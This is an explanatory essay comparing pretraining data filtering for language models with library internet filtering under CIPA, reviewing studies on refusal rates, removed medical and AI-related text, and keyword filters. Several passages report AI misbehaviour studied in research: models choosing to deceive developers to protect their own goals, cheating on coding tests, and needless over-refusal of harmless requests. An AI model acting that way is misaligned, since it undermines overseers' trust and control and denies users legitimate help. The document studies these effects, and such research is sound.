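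The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests at the end. From the third row on, each row adds something to the one above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model not trained on any unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But before the mathematics training, all the models they tested refused nearly every harmful request. So if filtering did any harm, it probably made refusals less durable but not impossible to teach.

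The larger improvements came from what the researchers added. Unsurprisingly, examples of refusing made a model refuse more often, so those rows don't show that training on harmful text is useful in itself.

Rewriting can also lose information. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent gently explains to a child that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The excerpt in the paper leaves out the place, the year, and the fact that people bought the postcards.

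Much of the same team later tested when to introduce these additions. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that, before post-training, a model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four they compared. It was also slightly less willing to answer ordinary requests than models that got the additions early. All four models used filtered pages, so this experiment doesn't compare filtering with no filtering.

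### Other tests of safety text

A different group, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), found a similar benefit from harmful text that comes with criticism. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, they made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and gave each a different final set of 500 million training tokens before post-training. One set consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or corrections of those answers.

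After fine-tuning, the copy given the critiques refused harmful requests no more often than a copy given ordinary educational web pages. But the next stage, preference training on general answers, lowered the refusal rate by 24 percentage points for the first copy and 32 for the second. Web text from a corpus with a different quality filter gave little or no protection against this drop.

The effect nearly vanished when the dose was a tiny fraction of the model's earlier training, so a developer who trains on trillions of tokens might need a much larger dose. The experiment doesn't show how large. The effect also depended on the critiques coming last.

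A more recent paper, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), reports that a model trained by Maini and colleagues' method largely kept its safety after further training, but was less useful in general than a model made safe by post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can produce unsafe behavior even if every page it learned from was safe, because it can combine what it learned and generalize from it. If that is right, filtering alone can't be relied on to make a model safe.

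### Teaching a model to refuse a subject it never learned

Rathi and Radford's experiments on removing medical text from training data seem to suggest the opposite. To test whether a developer could still control how a model responds to questions about the missing subject, they trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests normally, then tried them on new examples of both.

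The results depended on how they had removed the medical text:

- **Token removal:** the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- **Token masking:** the model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and it also answered ordinary requests.
- **Document filtering:** the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

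They argue that token removal worked because the task was easy. To refuse medical questions, the model only has to detect words it wasn't trained on. Recognizing toxicity is harder, because a hateful sentence may consist entirely of familiar words. If they are right, their result doesn't contradict that of Li and colleagues.

A further test supports the explanation. Simple classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as those using the unfiltered model's, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models' activity apparently indicated that a subject was unfamiliar, but did not reliably indicate which part of the subject the text covered.

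The account doesn't fully explain why document filtering did so badly. It may be because the filtering left medical words scattered through the remaining pages, which made familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart.

A developer who has removed instructions for making weapons might want the model to refuse all questions on the subject, and token removal could help with that. It would work poorly for subjects where the model should answer some questions and refuse others.

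### Removing talk about AI

Some researchers worry that a model could learn to misbehave by reading about AI systems that do. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human minds, such as pages about the murderous computer HAL 9000.

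The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining pages. It seems unlikely that almost a tenth of the web text was about how AI systems behave, so the list probably also removed many pages that mentioned AI only in passing.

The researchers also wrote millions of artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behave well in one set of documents and badly in the other. For some models, the researchers added either set to the training data, where it made up about 1% of the total.

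They then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to protect the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for models that were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
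|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 21% |

Filtering alone helped, unlike in Maini and colleagues' experiment, but the two filters removed different things. A model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it, whereas it may not need training on text about HAL 9000 to choose the honest one of two options.

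Good examples helped far more than filtering, and filtering added little once they were included. When the researchers added the examples only in the last 1% of training, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one after post-training (12% against 9%).

The artificial documents were about the same scenarios as the questions in the table, which could have inflated their effect. But before post-training, the good examples also lowered the misaligned share from 40% to 6% on questions the researchers hadn't used to write documents.

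The model that had read the bad examples was the worst of the five before post-training but better than the unfiltered model afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may have made that behavior easier to correct, as with 4chan. Models that got the bad examples only late in training still chose the misaligned action more than 40% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these results.

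Filtering also worsened one result on a personality test. Before post-training, the filtered model gave more answers typical of manipulative or callous people than the unfiltered model did. The researchers suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and that its answers were closer to random.

### A test on a more capable model

The effect of reading about AI may be weaker in models more like the ones people use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers gave one copy 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third none. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety.

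On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests that resembled real conversations, the good and bad examples had similar effects, and the copies with either kind did at least as well as the copy with neither. On tests that required the model to carry out tasks, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

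OpenAI tested adding text, not filtering it, so its results are only indirect evidence about removal. But if adding hundreds of thousands of stories about AI hardly changes a model's behavior in realistic tests, removing such stories from the web text may not change it much either. The company calls the results preliminary and notes that adding more stories, or adding them earlier, might work better.

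### Could losing harmless text cause needless refusals?

These experiments removed or added abusive text, pages rated unsafe, medical text, and discussion of AI. None isolated the effect of losing harmless pages about sexual health or harmless writing in a minority dialect.

Maini and colleagues may have come closest, by accident, to testing what happens when a filter removes harmless pages. They gave each page the higher of two harm ratings to let fewer harmful pages through, so training only on pages rated 0 probably excluded many harmless ones too. But because the model lost both kinds of page together, their effects can't be separated. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, they found no increase in needless refusals from the full method with all its additions. However, they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in the paper's introduction, so even that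 result is not entirely clear.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering could make a model too quick to refuse questions about sexual health. Suppose a blocklist removes most pornography and about half of the harmless pages about sex, as C4's list may have done. If the developer then teaches the model in post-training to refuse requests for explicit stories, a model that knows little about sex might learn to refuse anything that mentions it, including a teenager's question about contraception. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, whole-page filtering, the method blocklists use, was the one that led the model to refuse ordinary requests.

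The problem would probably be less severe than that, because a blocklist leaves many health pages in place. A developer can also include questions about contraception, with good answers, in post-training, and a few might be enough to correct the mistake.

A model might misunderstand a harmless request written in the dialect, or understand it but treat a word like "ass" as a sign of hostility. Post-training could cause the second mistake even without a filter, if the people who label the examples judge the dialect as harshly as the workers in Sap and colleagues' study did. A fair test would therefore have to give the same post-training to models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, then send them the same requests in both dialects.

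## Which library remedies carry over, and where does the comparison fail?

The library remedy that transfers best to training data is checking flagged pages again before deleting them. This requires few resources, and researchers have tried it in one large experiment. Unblocking on request, which helped the library filtering law survive in court, has only rough substitutes because a finished model contains no filter to switch off. The comparison also fails in several other ways, and some of the differences may justify more filtering than a library could defend.

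### How unblocking saved the law

In June 2003, the Supreme Court upheld CIPA by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association*. The six justices did not share a single opinion, but all of them pointed out that a librarian can unblock a page. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to choosing books, since most libraries had never stocked pornography. He accepted that filters block harmless pages, but he thought any constitutional problem disappeared because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock the page or turn off the filter. The government's lawyer had told the Court that patrons wouldn't have to explain their requests.

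Justices Kennedy and Breyer supplied the other two votes. Kennedy saw little to object to if librarians unblocked pages for adults without significant delay, but he left open the possibility of a new lawsuit if some libraries couldn't or wouldn't do so. Breyer thought asking a librarian to unblock a page was no more burdensome than requesting a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan.

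The dissenters doubted that unblocking would work this way. Justice Souter noted that the law allows but doesn't require a library to unblock a page, and only for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes". Justice Stevens argued that patrons who can't see a blocked page are unlikely to know whether it is worth asking for. He compared the law to requiring libraries to keep many of their books in unmarked, locked rooms.

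### How unblocking worked in practice

The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Reader's Block* (2005) gives some evidence for the dissenters, though the ACLU was not neutral, having sued to stop the law. The ACLU surveyed the state's 48 library systems before and after they all began filtering in July 2004, and 31 replied at least once. Officially, all of them offered unblocking.

Two ACLU staff members then tried the main library in Providence. A librarian questioned one of them about a blocked search for "nudism", made judgmental comments and refused to unblock it. Two weeks later, the library refused to unblock the official site of the photographer Robert Mapplethorpe for the other. (The filter had blocked the search because "nudism" contains the letters "udis", so it would also have blocked "prudish".)

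Many librarians didn't know what their software could do. Librarians at thirteen libraries, and officials at the consortium that ran the system, thought it could unblock only one site at a time, but a password turned off the whole filter for 30 minutes. Eleven libraries told patrons nothing beyond what appeared on the block screen, which asked for a password without explaining how to get one.

Requests were rare everywhere. Some librarians concluded that the filter caused no trouble, and one wrote that the "public loves the filter". A librarian in West Warwick suspected that patrons assumed they had done something wrong and didn't want to draw attention to it. The survey doesn't show who is right, because no one counted the patrons who hit a block and gave up.

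Later rulings also gave adults less than the government's lawyer had described. A rural library system in Washington State refused to turn off its filter for adults. According to the ACLU of Washington, which brought the case, a student, Sarah Bradburn, could not use the library's computers to research tobacco use by young people. She had no internet at home, so she had to travel to Spokane. The state's supreme court sided with the library six to three (American Libraries, *Washington Libraries Can Deny Adults Unfiltered Internet*, 2010). In 2012, a federal court ruled that unblocking selected sites on request was enough, according to the ACLU of Washington's *A FAQ on Library Filtering Policies in Washington State* (2012).

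### What could replace unblocking for a model?

The simplest substitute is to put the missing text in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed biology related to bioweapons. They tested the models on 1,000 questions based on summaries of research papers about that subject. The models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

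The same approach should work for a breast cancer leaflet, and an assistant with web search could find the leaflet itself. But the user or the assistant has to realize that something is missing. Stevens's objection is stronger here than it was for libraries, because a library patron at least saw a block screen. Adding a page to the prompt also restores facts more easily than familiarity with a dialect, which a model probably learns from many examples.

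Further training is a slower but more thorough remedy. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could use it to restore removed material without retraining a model from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early in training.

A developer could also offer two models. Souter suggested something similar for libraries, with filtered computers for children and unfiltered ones in an area for adults. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which everyone uses the same filtered model but it can search a database of the sensitive material only for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another training technique that can produce both versions of a model, and describes this as an advantage over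 filtering.

Limiting access to trusted users makes sense for dangerous biology. It would be a bad remedy for lost health information, because a teenager with a question about contraception would have to ask permission, as the patrons in Providence did. If a filter has removed harmless text by mistake, the developer should correct the filter before training the next model. But that won't help people using the current model, whereas a librarian can unblock a page with a password for the patron who needs it.

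### Milder settings

Milder settings had the best record in libraries. In the Kaiser study, they spared far more health sites and let through little extra pornography.

Some libraries blocked more than the law required. Rhode Island's consortium presented three categories as the minimum for complying with CIPA, but one of them, "Nudity", covered images that weren't overtly sexual and that the law doesn't require libraries to block. Four libraries added categories such as gambling or games. When one library blocked gambling, a technical fault spread the block to others, and a patron in West Warwick lost access to a site he visited regularly.

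A developer choosing a threshold or a list of subjects can measure the result before training begins, which few librarians had the time or tools to do.

### A second look at flagged text

Another way to make a filter milder is to let a word list select pages for checking instead of deleting them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter worked in two steps:

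1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject, and the researchers dropped those that were too common in ordinary biology. That left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "phage library". Any document with fewer than two of them stayed in the corpus.
2. **Classifier.** A small classifier read every document with two or more terms, one chunk at a time. It removed the document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

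The "strong" filter skipped the second step, the classifier, and deleted every document with two or more terms. That removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a smaller, more scientific set used at the end of training. The "weak" filter used the classifier only on the final set, which reduced removals there to 5.0%. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. They also trained a model with the classifier checking flagged documents throughout.

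The table shows average scores on questions about the target subject, where guessing would get about 25%, and on four general tests.

| Filter | Target subject | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strong (keywords only) | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Weak (second look in the final stage) | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Second look throughout | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The second look reduced the filter's effect only slightly. The strong filter lowered the target score by 9.8 points, and the filters with a second look lowered it by 9.2 or 9.3.

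The apparent gain in general ability is less certain. Most of it comes from LAMBADA, the last-word test, and the paper gives the unfiltered model's score on that test as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the model trained with the weak filter 44.8%, and the model trained with the strong filter 43.2%. So the second look may have prevented a small loss, but it probably didn't make the model better than using no filter.

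Using the second look throughout added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training, and using it only at the end added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% came from writing artificial examples to train the classifier.

### How much harmless text did the keywords catch?

On labelled test documents, the keywords had 98% recall and 44% to 58% precision, depending on the set. Their precision on the web was probably much lower. While preparing examples for the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label about 75,000 web documents that the keywords had flagged, and it classified only about 11% as belonging to the target subject. If those labels are roughly right, the strong filter deleted nearly eight harmless web documents for each one it was meant to remove.

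The second check did not correct every mistake. The weak filter still removed, for example, a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately set the classifier's threshold very low, at 0.0105. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed only 0.9% of the main training data, about a ninth of what the keywords alone would have removed. They released a model trained on data filtered at this higher threshold but left it out of their comparison of filters.

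A developer could use the same design for sexual or offensive text, so that a page containing the word "sex" would go to a classifier instead of being deleted. This should take a similar amount of computation, because C4's word list also matched about 8% of documents. But a classifier that mistakes African American English for abuse would remove many of the same pages as the word list. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology, so it doesn't show how many sex-education pages a classifier would save.

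### Open lists and outside audits

Souter quoted the trial court's finding that libraries choosing a filter's categories "do not really know what they are blocking". But outsiders could test the products, and Cyber Patrol's maker corrected most of its errors after Edelman published them.

Outsiders can't test a filter that a developer runs privately before training. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, by what method or how well it worked. The researchers disclosed more about their own filtering. They published their code and models, a random sample of 100 blocklist terms and some of the removed documents, but withheld the full collection of removed text as a precaution.

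How much a developer releases should depend on what the filter is for. Developers have little reason to hide a list of rude words, but a list of terms from bioweapons research could direct someone to dangerous papers, and a published spam filter would help spammers evade it. Removed text is riskier to release than a list because it may include captions of illegal images, private information or the dangerous material itself. A developer could instead let independent researchers read a random sample of it under supervision.

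The safest disclosure is probably the share of harmless pages that a filter removes, broken down by subject, dialect and the group a page mentions. Researchers could assemble a public set of sex-education pages, old newspapers and writing in different dialects, and each developer could report how much of it their filter removed, without publishing the filter. The calculation has to include pages that no filter flagged, which the 2026 audit left out of its rates by group. Researchers would also need to keep some test pages secret, because a developer could otherwise correct the filter's mistakes on the public pages without fixing their cause, as a library filtering company could when it unblocked the sites on a published list.

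Disclosure matters even more when other developers reuse a corpus. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that someone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. A record of what each filter removed would let later developers correct its mistakes, especially if the removed pages were still available.

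### Labels, lower weights and rewriting

Librarians have long opposed labels. In 1957 the American Library Association called them "a censor's tool", after a campaign to make New Jersey libraries label books that favored communism. In 1973 it also opposed keeping certain books off the open shelves so that patrons had to ask for them, which it considered a subtle form of censorship. Both practices can discourage a reader from picking up a book.

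Labeling may suit training data better than it suited libraries, because a label can't embarrass a model. A label could mark a passage as an insult, a quotation or a newspaper column from 1890. But the model has to learn to use the label, and the warnings proposed along with Celadon weren't tested to see whether a model would. A model could also learn a prejudice from labels if a classifier marks harmless writing in a dialect as "toxic".

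Lower weights work more like the restricted shelf. GPT-3's developers gave low-scoring pages a smaller chance of inclusion, and Olmo 3's developers adjusted the share of whole topics. A model can still learn something from the pages that remain. But if a subject was already rare, a low weight can amount to deletion. Neither project seems to have measured how much text about sexual health or in dialect it kept.

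Rewriting has had more testing. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find toxic passages and reword them while keeping their meaning. It reports that models trained on the reworded text produced less toxic output and that the data remained useful. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a capable enough general model can do the rewriting without special training. These results fit Maini and colleagues' finding that adding rewritten pages made a model safer than filtering alone did.

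The library record gives a reason for caution, since CYBERsitter reversed the meaning of a sentence about the Catholic Church by deleting one word. A language model is unlikely to make such a crude mistake, but it might turn dialect into standard English or lose the details of a historical source, as happened to the page about the Duluth lynchings. Both changes would improve the text's toxicity score.

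O'Brien and colleagues tried a more extreme kind of rewriting. They had a language model put false information into papers on their target subject, then trained filtered models on the altered papers. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but found no convincing evidence that it worked better than filtering alone. In several tests, training on the altered papers raised the models' scores on the target subject. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

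### Where the comparison fails

The legal argument over library filters was about people's access to information. Breyer wrote that CIPA "directly restricts the public's receipt of information", and the First Amendment protects that receipt to some extent. A language model has no right to receive information. Its users have an interest in good answers, but the First Amendment limits governments, and most developers are private companies.

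Even the reader's right is uncertain in parts of the United States. Price (2025), in *5th Circuit Rules Texas Library Patrons Have No First Amendment Right*, reported that a federal appeals court ruled 10 to 7 against patrons in Llano County, Texas. The county had removed 17 books from its libraries, some about race and gender, according to The Texas Tribune. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025, so the ruling stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as the American Library Association (2025) noted with concern. The case for careful training filters therefore has to rest on how the removals affect people who use the model, rather than on a right taken from library law.

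Souter's main objection to library filters applies to some training filters but not others. Libraries have to select books because money and shelf space are limited, but blocking a web page saves neither. Souter therefore compared blocking to buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages. AI developers do face a limit, because they pay for computing on every page they train on. Dropping spam to make room for better text is like declining to buy a bad book. Deleting a page only because it contains the word "sex" is closer to cutting up the encyclopedia, since the page might be better than whatever replaces it.

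A corpus repeats most common facts, so developers can worry less than librarians about isolated errors, like the blocked website of the orphanage in Honduras, and more about errors that repeatedly affect the same subject or way of writing.

Another difference favors stricter filtering. Library patrons usually choose what to read and can leave a page that offends them. People who use a language model don't choose its training text, and an insult the model learned from a forum could appear in an answer to a question about something else. A librarian's advice to ignore a book that another patron wants would not help these users, because they can't see the insult coming.

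The comparison is weakest for dangerous knowledge. Stevens called CIPA a "statutory blunderbuss" because it blocked so much harmless speech. A library that blocked eight harmless pages for every pornographic one would be hard to defend. A developer could reasonably accept that ratio when filtering out instructions that could help someone start an epidemic, because the possible harm is much greater and the strong filter barely changed general test scores. A developer that publishes a model's parameters also can't recall downloaded copies, so removing the knowledge beforehand may be one of the few lasting safeguards. These arguments don't apply to a word list that removes advice on breastfeeding.

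### The best case for broad filtering

Broad filtering makes the most sense when missing one harmful document could matter a lot and most of the harmless text it removes is replaceable. *Deep Ignorance* shows that, by filtering, a developer can remove most of a model's advantage over guessing on questions about a hazardous subject, using less than 1% of the training compute. Trusted users can still get the information through a prompt or a database. Rathi and Radford consider filtering the safer option because developers lack robust ways to control such knowledge after training.

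The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this case with reservations. It describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and apparently more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. It also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason for that difference. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model can't easily acquire it once those documents are removed. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a filtered model can still do both. They present this as speculation, and it doesn't fit every result. Tice and colleagues got models to choose fewer misaligned actions by removing discussion of AI from the training data. But the explanation shows how filtering could work well for biology and poorly for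 teaching refusals.

### The best case against it

For offensive text, a broad filter offers less benefit and its mistakes do more harm. Post-training can already make a model much less abusive, and the experiments with 4chan text and with pages rated unsafe suggest that filtering may make that training less effective. The harmless text that crude filters remove is concentrated in writing about sexuality and in some minority dialects, and other pages may not make up for the loss. Checking flagged pages a second time would avoid many of these errors for very little money, so it is hard to justify deleting every page that matches a word list.

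*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* raises a broader objection, which would apply even to a filter that made no mistakes. A keyword filter that removes instructions for making a weapon can also be used to remove mentions of a historical event, and a good classifier can be used to remove a viewpoint. Users would have trouble noticing either omission. A library patron blocked from a site could at least go to another library, as Bradburn did, but several competing models may be trained on the same filtered corpus.

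Supporters of filtering can reply that developers have to select their data somehow, and that a government determined to censor a model could work out how to delete pages without help from safety researchers. This reply is fairly convincing when the filter is narrow and its developer discloses what it removes, but much less so when the filter is broad and secret, because no outsider could tell whether it removed only material about weapons.
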